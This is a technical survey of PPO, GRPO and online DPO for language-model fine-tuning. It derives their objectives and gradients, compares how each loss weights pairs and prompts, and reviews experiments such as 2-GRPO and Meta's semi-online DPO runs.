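# Whether online DPO can match PPO and GRPO reinforcement learning

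## What PPO, GRPO and online DPO are, and what separates them

Direct preference optimization (DPO), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are methods for fine-tuning a language model so that its responses score higher on some measure of quality. Developers apply them after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good responses. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods. The model generates responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. DPO, which dates from 2023, does without this loop of generating and rating. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better and one worse, with a loss much like a classifier's. Online DPO restores the loop by applying DPO's loss to pairs generated by the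 current model, so it trains on fresh responses, as PPO and GRPO do.

### The shared objective and the training loop

Reinforcement learning calls the language model in training the *policy*, and treats it as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the model that anchors the policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned version from which training starts. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number for the quality of a response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looks for the policy that solves

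$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the usual reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

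The reward commonly comes from one of two places. For open-ended tasks such as chat, developers train a *reward model* on pairs of responses that people have compared. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ to the difference between their rewards,

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the final answer or running unit tests, which makes it a *verifiable reward*. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, part of a course on RLHF, points out that the same reinforcement learning algorithms serve both cases. The KL penalty matters less with a verifier, he adds, because a correct check leaves the policy less to exploit, and some developers drop it altogether.

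In the Meta study *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DPO and GRPO through the same pipeline, which illustrates the training loop well. A *generator*, a copy of the policy on separate processors, writes several responses to each prompt. A reward model or a rule-based checker scores them. The software then assembles a batch of preference pairs for DPO or whole scored groups for GRPO, and the trainer uses it to update the policy. From time to time, the trainer copies its new weights back to the generator. Only the batch assembly and the update differ between the two methods.

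### PPO: a learned baseline and a clipped update

A response is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model samples one after another, so nobody can simply differentiate the expected reward through the sampling. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient from samples instead:

$$\hat g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The *advantage* $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline, and it sets the sign and size of the step. Without a baseline, every response to an easy prompt would look good and every response to a hard one bad. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because token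 probabilities sum to one, which makes the extra term average to zero.

PPO gets its baseline from a *value function*, a second network that predicts, at each point in a response, how much reward is still to come. In language-model training the reward at each token is the negative KL cost of that token, and the last token also receives the score of the whole response. PPO then computes how far each step beat the value function's prediction,

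$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, and $\lambda$, for which Lambert gives 0.95 as a typical value, trades noise against bias. Through this calculation, which goes by the name of generalized advantage estimation, a single score for a whole answer turns into a separate signal for each token.

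The second ingredient deals with reuse. Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ and limits how much the policy can gain by moving the ratio away from 1:

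$$J_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the gradient for a token with a positive advantage is zero once the policy has made it more than 1.2 times as likely. If the policy has made such a token less likely, the gradient remains, however far the ratio has fallen. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when the ratio has moved too far in the direction that raises the objective.

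Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The objective without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than random, because training went badly wrong on one task. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the average was 0.82, and the best of the KL-penalty variants reached 0.74. These results show why the clip is used, but they are weak evidence about language models because they come from small networks on control problems. Language-model training commonly uses both the clip, which limits movement within one batch, and the penalty against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which limits drift over the whole run.

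PPO uses a lot of memory because a standard run holds four models: the policy, the value function, the reference model and the reward model.

### GRPO: the group as baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO mainly to get rid of the value function. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is awkward to train, because the only real score arrives at the last token while the value function has to be accurate at every one. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

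$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token of a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

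The objective keeps PPO's clip and moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big)\Bigg],$$

with the per-token estimate $D_{i,t}=u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's.

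In practice, the ratio and clip often have no effect. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 sampled responses per question and a single policy update after each round of sampling. With one update per batch, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model, so the ratio is 1 and the clip never acts. The update is then a plain policy gradient that weights each token by $\hat A_i+\beta(u-1)$. Lanchantin and colleagues also use one update per batch, because they argue that nobody has proved the ratio correction sound for an advantage that covers a whole response. They omit the division by $|y_i|$, which can bias training towards certain lengths, and compute the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. "GRPO" therefore refers to several closely related updates, and two papers that report results for it may have used different ones.

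### Where the DPO loss comes from

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the problem has an exact solution on paper, and that the solution lets one write the reward in terms of the policy. The first step is to fold the KL penalty into the expectation. For a fixed prompt the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]+\beta\log Z(x),$$

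where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Raising $\beta$ weakens the reweighting and keeps the policy closer to the reference.

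Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model. The *partition function* $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The intractable sum is gone. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and maximizing the likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

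$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\bigg[\log\sigma\bigg(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\bigg)\bigg].$$

The term in square brackets is the *log-ratio margin*, which is the chosen response's gain in log-probability over the reference model minus the rejected response's gain. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the policy then raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, the margin is 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the modeled probability that the human prefers the chosen response is then $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

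Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so in principle the cancelled term carried no information that mattered. The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that the policy can represent any distribution. It also applies only at the optimum, which a finite training run never quite reaches. Lanchantin and colleagues write that DPO has no theoretical guarantee linking a fall in its loss to a rise in expected reward.

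The DPO loss takes a prompt, two responses and a label for which response is preferred. It does not depend on which model wrote the responses or when, whereas PPO's update assumes that its samples come from the current policy or one very close to it.

### From offline to online DPO

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, people mark the better one, and the policy is trained on this fixed set. Developers often skip the sampling and download a public preference dataset whose responses came from another model. To bring the reference model closer to the source of such data, Rafailov and colleagues advised first fine-tuning it on the chosen responses. Both versions are *offline DPO*, although the responses come from an early copy of the policy in the first and from a different model in the second.

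Lanchantin and colleagues cover the rest of the range by varying $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the generator.

- Offline DPO has $s=\infty$. The generator receives the policy's weights once, before training, and never again.
- Semi-online DPO has a finite $s$ above 1. They tried 5, 10 and 100. With $s=10$, the model that wrote a given response is at most nine updates behind the policy that learns from it.
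- Online DPO has $s=1$. Each batch comes from the policy as it stands at that step, which makes the data *on-policy*. Responses from any other source, older versions of the policy included, are *off-policy*.

*Iterative DPO* is an older practice at the slow end of this scale. It trains the model on the whole set of prompts, generates new responses with the resulting model, labels them, and repeats for a few rounds. There is no sharp line between iterative and semi-online DPO. In the Meta group's chat experiments, one pass through the 1,000 prompts in batches of 32 took about 32 steps, so semi-online DPO with an interval of 32 steps would have been the same as iterative DPO.

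The reference model in the DPO loss can also either stay fixed or be updated whenever the generator is. If it is updated, $\beta$ penalizes distance from a recent version of the policy, so the loss doesn't directly penalize total drift from the starting model. GRPO has the same option. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative variant that resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round.

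### The scorer that online DPO needs

DPO's main attraction was that it needs no reward model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) accordingly classes DPO as "reward-free" and PPO as "reward-based". The "reward-free" label fits offline DPO, which trains on pairs that people have already judged, but not online DPO, which trains on responses the policy has just written. People cannot label these pairs as fast as training produces them, so a reward model, another language model or a verifier has to judge them. The paper notes that iterative versions of DPO rely on a learned reward model.

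In the Meta experiments, a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scores all the sampled responses to a chat prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. For mathematics, a tool called Math-Verify compares each final answer with the reference answer. The software then pairs a random correct response with a random incorrect one. It skips prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, which give GRPO no signal either.

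Online DPO with a reward model uses three models (policy, reference model, reward model), the same number as GRPO and one fewer than PPO. Flaws in the reward model also affect what the policy learns. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, online DPO will train the policy to write long answers, as PPO would.

### What "DPO versus PPO" mixes together

A comparison between offline DPO and PPO changes at least three things at once: the loss (the formula that turns judged responses into a parameter update), the source of the responses (which model generated them, and how many updates ago), and the source of the labels (who or what decided which response was better). The labels can differ even when both methods start from the same human comparisons. DPO trains directly on those comparisons, while PPO uses them to train a reward model and then learns from that model's scores for new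 responses. These scores are far more numerous than the human comparisons and are sometimes wrong.

*DeepSeekMath* separated the methods in much the same way in 2024. It writes the gradients of supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO in one form, as the log-probability gradient times a coefficient, averaged over a data source. It then classifies the methods by data source, reward function and the algorithm that computes the coefficient. DPO takes responses from the initial supervised model and judgments from a rule or from people, while GRPO takes responses from the current policy and scores from a reward model. They also compute the coefficient differently. The classification includes an online version of a simpler method, which trains only on the model's own correct answers, but no online version of DPO.

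| Comparison | Loss | Age and source of responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO and PPO | changes | changes | usually changes: fixed human verdicts against reward-model scores |
| Offline DPO and online DPO | same | changes | same only if one scorer labels both sets of pairs |
| Online DPO and GRPO | changes | same | same, if both use one scorer |

Real experiments are rarely as clean as the ones in the table. In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, the reference model was updated along with the generator for online DPO but stayed fixed for offline DPO and GRPO, and $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO. These choices are reasonable, since each method needs its own tuning, but they mean that even comparing online DPO with GRPO changes somewhat more than the loss.

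Xu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that PPO outperformed DPO across their tests, argue that DPO has fundamental limitations, and much of their argument concerns responses that the preference data do not cover. Lambert holds that in most RLHF setups the quality of the data and the reward signal matters most, and that the algorithm mostly affects stability, efficiency and engineering effort, though he also says that reinforcement learning updates help models in ways that are hard to measure. If DPO's loss function caused the gap in the early comparisons, DPO should still trail PPO and GRPO when it receives equally fresh responses and the same scorer. If stale responses caused the gap, most of it should close as $s$ falls towards 1. If the advantage came from the reward model, offline DPO should already improve when that model relabels its old pairs, without any new responses.

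## How the two losses treat the same responses

Suppose DPO and GRPO receive the same responses to the same prompts, all sampled from the current policy, and a verifier has marked each response correct or wrong. Any difference between the two updates then comes from the loss. With these binary rewards, GRPO's update contrasts the correct responses in a group with the wrong ones. DPO also contrasts responses, in pairs, so we can compare the two gradients term by term.

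### Both gradients are correct minus wrong

Take one prompt and a group of $K$ responses, of which $m$ are correct and $n$ are wrong. Write $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction in parameter space that makes the whole response $y$ more likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, the group's mean reward is $m/K$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/K$. GRPO's advantage is then $\sqrt{n/m}$ for every correct response and $-\sqrt{m/n}$ for every wrong one. Weighting each response's gradient by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

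$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac1K\Big[m\sqrt{\tfrac nm}\;\bar s^{+}-n\sqrt{\tfrac mn}\;\bar s^{-}\Big]=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big),$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ is the average gradient of the correct responses and $\bar s^{-}$ that of the wrong ones.

For DPO, let $h$ be the log-ratio margin of a pair. Differentiating the loss gives an update of

$$g_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big].$$

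The reference model affects only $h$, so for a given pair it changes the size of the update but not its direction. If every correct–wrong pair in the group has the same margin, averaging the updates over all $mn$ pairs gives $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-})$. This is GRPO's contrast with a different positive coefficient.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, used this result to class GRPO and DPO together as contrastive learning, which raises positive examples relative to negative ones. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, also derived the contrast for GRPO and kept the clip in their formula. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, state the match between the two methods as a theorem. It holds under these conditions:

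- Rewards are 0 or 1, and the group contains at least one correct and one wrong response.
- No token has reached GRPO's clipping limit.
- GRPO does not divide each response's gradient by the response's length. The original version does, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a fifth as much as a token in a 200-token answer with the same advantage. DPO adds up the tokens without dividing.
- GRPO's separate KL penalty is left out. DPO has no such term, because its reference model acts through the weight.

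Truong and colleagues' theorem supports only the conclusion that the DPO and GRPO updates are both positive combinations of the same pair differences. They infer from it that DPO preserves GRPO's optimization direction, but different positive weights can produce different directions. Suppose the contrast for one prompt raises a parameter by 1 and the contrast for another lowers it by 1. Weighting these contrasts by 0.5 and 0.33 raises the parameter, but swapping the weights lowers it.

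### How the weights differ within a pair

With $\beta=0.1$, DPO gives a pair a weight of $0.1\times\sigma(0)=0.05$ at the start of training, when the margin is 0. At a margin of 20, the weight falls to $0.1\times\sigma(-2)\approx0.012$, less than a quarter of its starting value. If the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −20, the weight is about 0.088. GRPO's weight depends only on the numbers of correct and wrong responses, so it does not shrink as the margin grows. The absolute sizes of the weights matter little because the learning rate rescales them, but their relative sizes determine which pairs dominate an update.

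A small change per token can produce a margin of 20, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If both responses have 500 tokens, the policy can reach that margin by making each token of the chosen response about 2% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 2% less likely. Repeated training on a fixed set of pairs can therefore push many margins into the range where DPO's gradient fades.

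This affects fresh responses less. A policy rarely samples a response that it has made much less likely, so the wrong answers in a new batch tend to be ones whose log-probability has not fallen far. Li and colleagues measured something close to the DPO margin in GRPO runs on mathematics. Between 2,500 and 3,000 training steps, the average log-ratio of correct samples exceeded that of wrong samples by 0.27 for Qwen3-4B and 0.56 for Phi-4-mini, two small language models. At such margins, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would give a weight of about 0.049, close to its starting value. These are averages from policies trained with GRPO, and individual pairs can differ greatly from them, but they suggest that the fading weight matters little when the responses are new. Resetting the reference model to the current policy would momentarily remove the fading, since every margin would return to 0.

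### How the weights differ between prompts

The losses also divide their effort differently between prompts. For groups of eight, the weights on the contrast $\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}$ are as follows.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Standard GRPO, $\sqrt{mn}/8$ | GRPO without division by the standard deviation, $mn/64$ | DPO averaged over all pairs, margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
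| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Standard GRPO gives a prompt with one correct answer about two-thirds of the weight of a prompt with four. Without the division, which Lanchantin and colleagues left out of their version, the share falls to 44%. DPO weights the two prompts equally. If one *sums* the DPO loss over all pairs instead of averaging, a prompt with four correct answers supplies 16 pairs and a prompt with one supplies 7, and the weights become proportional to $mn$. At a margin of 0, summed DPO is thus the same update as GRPO without the division, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. (Lanchantin and colleagues also tried DPO on all pairs in their mathematics experiments.)

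A short calculation shows what is at stake in these weights. Let $p$ be the policy's pass rate on a prompt, the probability that a sampled response is correct. Averaged over everything the policy might write, $s(y)$ is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. The average gradients of correct and wrong responses must therefore point in opposite directions, and the gradient of the pass rate is

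$$\nabla_\theta\,p=p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{wrong}]\big).$$

So on any single prompt, the update in each column of the table raises the pass rate on average. The updates differ only in which prompts they prioritize.

Online DPO coincides with the ordinary policy gradient when it samples two responses per prompt and the reference model equals the current policy, so that the margin is 0. The two responses receive different marks with probability $2p(1-p)$, and DPO then applies the weight $\beta/2$. The expected update is therefore $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the contrast, which equals $\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,p$. The match is no longer exact with larger groups or once the margins move away from 0.

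Both methods also need a mixed group, with at least one correct and one wrong response. At a pass rate of 10%, two samples are mixed with probability $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$, and eight samples with probability $1-0.9^8-0.1^8\approx57\%$. This is only a weak argument for large groups, because four separate groups of two, which also use eight samples, contain at least one mixed pair 55% of the time.

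Variants of GRPO provide evidence on whether the priorities matter. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and the division by length. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports that, averaged over different numbers of attempts per problem, Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO by 0.5 and 0.8 points in two comparisons and by about four in a third. *F-GRPO* (2026) changes the weighting more deliberately, with a factor that reduces the weight of prompts the model already solves often. On Qwen2.5-7B, the change in single-attempt accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.7 across nine benchmarks. With 32 attempts per problem, the gain was as much as 10 points. Prompt weighting can therefore make a measurable difference, especially to the range of problems that a model solves at least occasionally. But it is unlikely to cause a lasting gap between the losses, because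 a developer can weight each DPO pair by $\sqrt{mn}/K$ or any other factor.

### GRPO with only two responses

If GRPO learns by contrasting responses, it should still work with groups of two, the smallest that allow a contrast. Wu and colleagues tested this with 2-GRPO. Standardizing two unequal rewards always gives +1 and −1, so the update makes the correct response more likely and the wrong one less likely. If the rewards are equal, the method skips the prompt. Wu and colleagues describe 2-GRPO as an online variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), but it keeps GRPO's probability ratio and clip and lacks DPO's logistic weight and reference-based margin. They did not train DPO itself.

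Wu and colleagues argue that two samples are enough to estimate a baseline because the estimate has to be right only on average. At a pass rate of 10%, a correct response has a 90% chance of a wrong partner, so its average advantage is 0.9. A wrong response has a correct partner 10% of the time, which makes its average advantage −0.1. These averages equal the reward minus the pass rate, which is what a perfect baseline would give. A large group in standard GRPO produces the same values divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Using only two samples adds noise, but putting more prompts into each batch can offset it.

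Wu and colleagues compared 2-GRPO with GRPO on groups of 16. The models were Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Training ran for ten passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems. Each batch held 512 responses, from 256 prompts with two responses each for 2-GRPO and 32 prompts with 16 each for GRPO. 2-GRPO therefore made about an eighth as many updates, so they raised its learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$.

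Across five mathematics benchmarks, 2-GRPO reached 98.1% of the average performance of the larger groups. It used 150,000 responses instead of 1.2 million, and 21% of the training time. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH dataset, average accuracy over the five benchmarks was slightly higher with pairs (40.4%) than with the larger groups (39.9%).

The 98.1% slightly overstates the method's performance because it includes what the models could already do before training. The distilled model started at an average of 33.3%. Training with pairs raised this to 42.2%, and training with groups of 16 raised it to 43.8%, so pairs achieved about 85% of the improvement that groups of 16 did. The same model also had the largest single shortfall, on AIME 2025, a hard competition set. It solved 46.8% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with pairs, compared with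 56.4% after training with groups of 16.

Small groups are most open to doubt on hard problems. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a question that the model first solves on its tenth attempt. A group of eight responses yields no signal on that question, while two to four are enough to produce a contrast on an easier one. Wu and colleagues prove, however, that pairs spread over several rounds are at least as likely to find a correct answer as one large group, if the total number of responses is the same and training does not lower the pass rate.

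Their main experiment used unequal totals. Over ten passes, 2-GRPO sampled 20 responses per problem, while GRPO with groups of 16 sampled 160. If the pass rate on a problem stayed at 1%, the chance of seeing a correct answer would be about 18% with 20 samples and 80% with 160. The AIME result is consistent with this, although one benchmark score cannot establish the cause. In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues drew new samples whenever both responses in a pair were right or both were wrong. 2-GRPO then overtook groups of 16 in less time, so at least part of the shortfall came from discarding such pairs rather than from using pairs.

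In other experiments, more responses also helped, but the useful minimum was higher. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Groups of four beat groups of two, and groups of eight added little. Larger groups also took more compute per step in these runs, so group size and the amount of data rose together. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that larger groups led to more learning from the same number of distinct prompts. Small groups did better when compute was limited, but large ones overtook them when it was plentiful. These results don't suggest that learning from pairs is itself a disadvantage. Most of the benefit of groups seems to come from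 the number of responses, and DPO can also use many responses by sampling and pairing them.

Wu and colleagues' explanation of why the contrast reduces noise is less convincing than their results. They suppose that the gradients of the correct and the wrong response are positively correlated, so that subtracting one from the other cancels shared noise. But two responses sampled independently for the same prompt have uncorrelated gradients. Any correlation has to come from differences between prompts, and the calculation above showed that the average gradients of correct and wrong responses point in opposite directions. The standard explanation of how a baseline reduces noise does not require a positive correlation.

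### Rewards that are more than right or wrong

The match between the losses depends on binary rewards. A reward model gives continuous scores, and DPO uses only their order. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 10. GRPO assigns them advantages of about −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and +1.70, so the response that scored 10 gets the largest weight. DPO on the best and worst responses ignores the two in the middle. DPO on all pairs uses them, but at equal margins it pushes the response that scored 3 above the one that scored 2 as hard as it pushes 10 above 1.

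GRPO discards some of the same information. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale, so two responses scoring 5.0 and 5.1 get the same advantages of ±1 as two scoring 1 and 9. GRPO does preserve the relative spacing between scores in groups of three or more responses.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places both kinds of method in one framework, ordered by how much information about the reward each loss requires. PPO and related methods move the policy directly towards a distribution that favors high-reward responses. A second group treats the policy's log-probabilities as an implied reward and fits it to the true reward by least squares, which requires the intractable partition function. A third group fits only the difference between two rewards, so the partition function cancels. DPO belongs to the last group, which requires only information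 about which response won.

Pairs can carry reward magnitudes if the loss fits reward differences. With a reference model included, such a loss trains the log-ratio margin towards the reward gap divided by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.1 gives a target margin of 1, and a gap of 2 gives a target of 20. Ordinary DPO could recover the same information if the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. A response that is better by 0.1 would then win about 52% of the time, and one that is better by 2 about 88%. Online DPO normally labels the higher-scoring response as the winner every time, so both preferences look equally certain.

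This also affects where training ends, even without a reward model. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta=0.1$, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective has a margin of $1/0.1=10$ between every correct and every wrong response. DPO on a verifier's labels keeps increasing the margin past 10, because the correct response wins every time and a larger margin always lowers the loss. The weight at a margin of 10 is still 0.027. GRPO also has hardly any stopping point in practice, since a typical $\beta$ of 0.001 puts it at a margin of 1,000. The dropped magnitudes are therefore unlikely to cause a gap in mathematics and code. They could cause a lasting gap in chat if the size of a score difference reflects a real difference in quality and is not mostly noise in the reward model.

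### Clipping acts on tokens, DPO's weight on whole responses

GRPO clips each token separately, whereas DPO has no limit on single tokens. A log-probability gain of 5 on the chosen response may come from 500 tokens that each gained 0.01, or from one token that became 148 times as likely. DPO's weight is the same in both cases, but GRPO's clip would have removed the single token's gradient once that token became 1.2 times as likely.

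When each batch gets a single update, clipping never takes effect, so it cannot explain a difference between GRPO and online DPO. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) also assumes a single update per batch to simplify its theoretical analysis. Clipping may matter in runs with several updates per batch, but Lian points out that even then it cannot prevent the policy from ending up outside the clipping range.

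### Online DPO does not differentiate through its sampling

Online DPO samples a pair of responses from the current policy and then treats it as fixed data. The full derivative of the expected loss would also include a term for how changing the parameters changes which pairs are sampled. Unlike a policy gradient, online DPO omits this term.

The omission is probably harmless, and perhaps desirable, because a policy can lower its expected DPO loss by sampling pairs it already ranks correctly, which does not improve its responses. More importantly, under the assumptions of the original derivation, the omission does not change the endpoint of training. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy has reached $\pi^*$, the reweighted reference model, then the policy's implied preference probability $q=\sigma(\beta h)$ equals the true one for every pair. With probability $q$ the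 label pushes the margin up with weight $\beta(1-q)$, and with probability $1-q$ it pushes the margin down with weight $\beta q$. These pushes cancel on average, whichever pairs the policy samples.

If preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, no policy can satisfy every pair, and the sampling distribution determines which pairs count most. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimal policy for any fixed sampling distribution that covers all responses. In online DPO the distribution changes with the policy, so this guarantee applies to the optimization problem at each step, not to the whole run.

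Su and colleagues go further and claim to prove that DPO's target is not $\pi^*$. Their preference loss draws its pairs from the current policy and includes a term, absent from DPO, for how clear-cut the labels are. This term changes only when the sampling does. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the cancellation above, which holds for any set of pairs under the original assumptions. It is more plausible where those assumptions fail, for instance where a dataset leaves out some responses and the loss does not directly constrain them. Sampling from the current policy reduces that problem because any response the policy is likely to give is also likely to appear in training.

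### Credit within a response

Both GRPO and DPO assign a single number to a whole response. If a solution has nine steps and goes wrong at the sixth, both penalize the five sound steps along with the bad one. Contrasting the wrong response with a correct one partly corrects this. When the two responses begin with the same tokens, the gradients of the shared beginning are identical and cancel in $s(y_w)-s(y_l)$, so only the tokens from the point where the responses diverge contribute to the update. The cancellation is exact for DPO, and for GRPO without length division. Neither method distinguishes the decisive step from those around it after the responses diverge.

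PPO's value function can assign different credit to different steps in a response. If its estimate of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model writes a faulty step, the one-step advantage there is −0.5, while steps that leave the estimate unchanged get an advantage near 0. Of all the differences between the losses, this one is most likely to keep PPO ahead of online DPO. It cannot explain why GRPO would outperform online DPO, because GRPO spreads credit as evenly as DPO does.

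Whether PPO gains from this in practice depends on how accurate the value function is. Lian's comparison shows no clear gain. The best overall results on four reasoning benchmarks came from a version of DAPO, a descendant of GRPO that has no value function. The experiment used one small model and one training game, so it is weak evidence about long solutions, where finer credit should matter most. Lian also credits DAPO's "token-level" loss with finer feedback at each step, but the term is misleading because the loss only changes how much long responses count relative to short ones. Every token in a response still has the same advantage.

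Li and colleagues tried another way to extract more information from the group. When computing the probability of a correct response, they included the wrong ones in the policy's context, and vice versa. This raised GRPO's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and the method does not identify which step caused the error.

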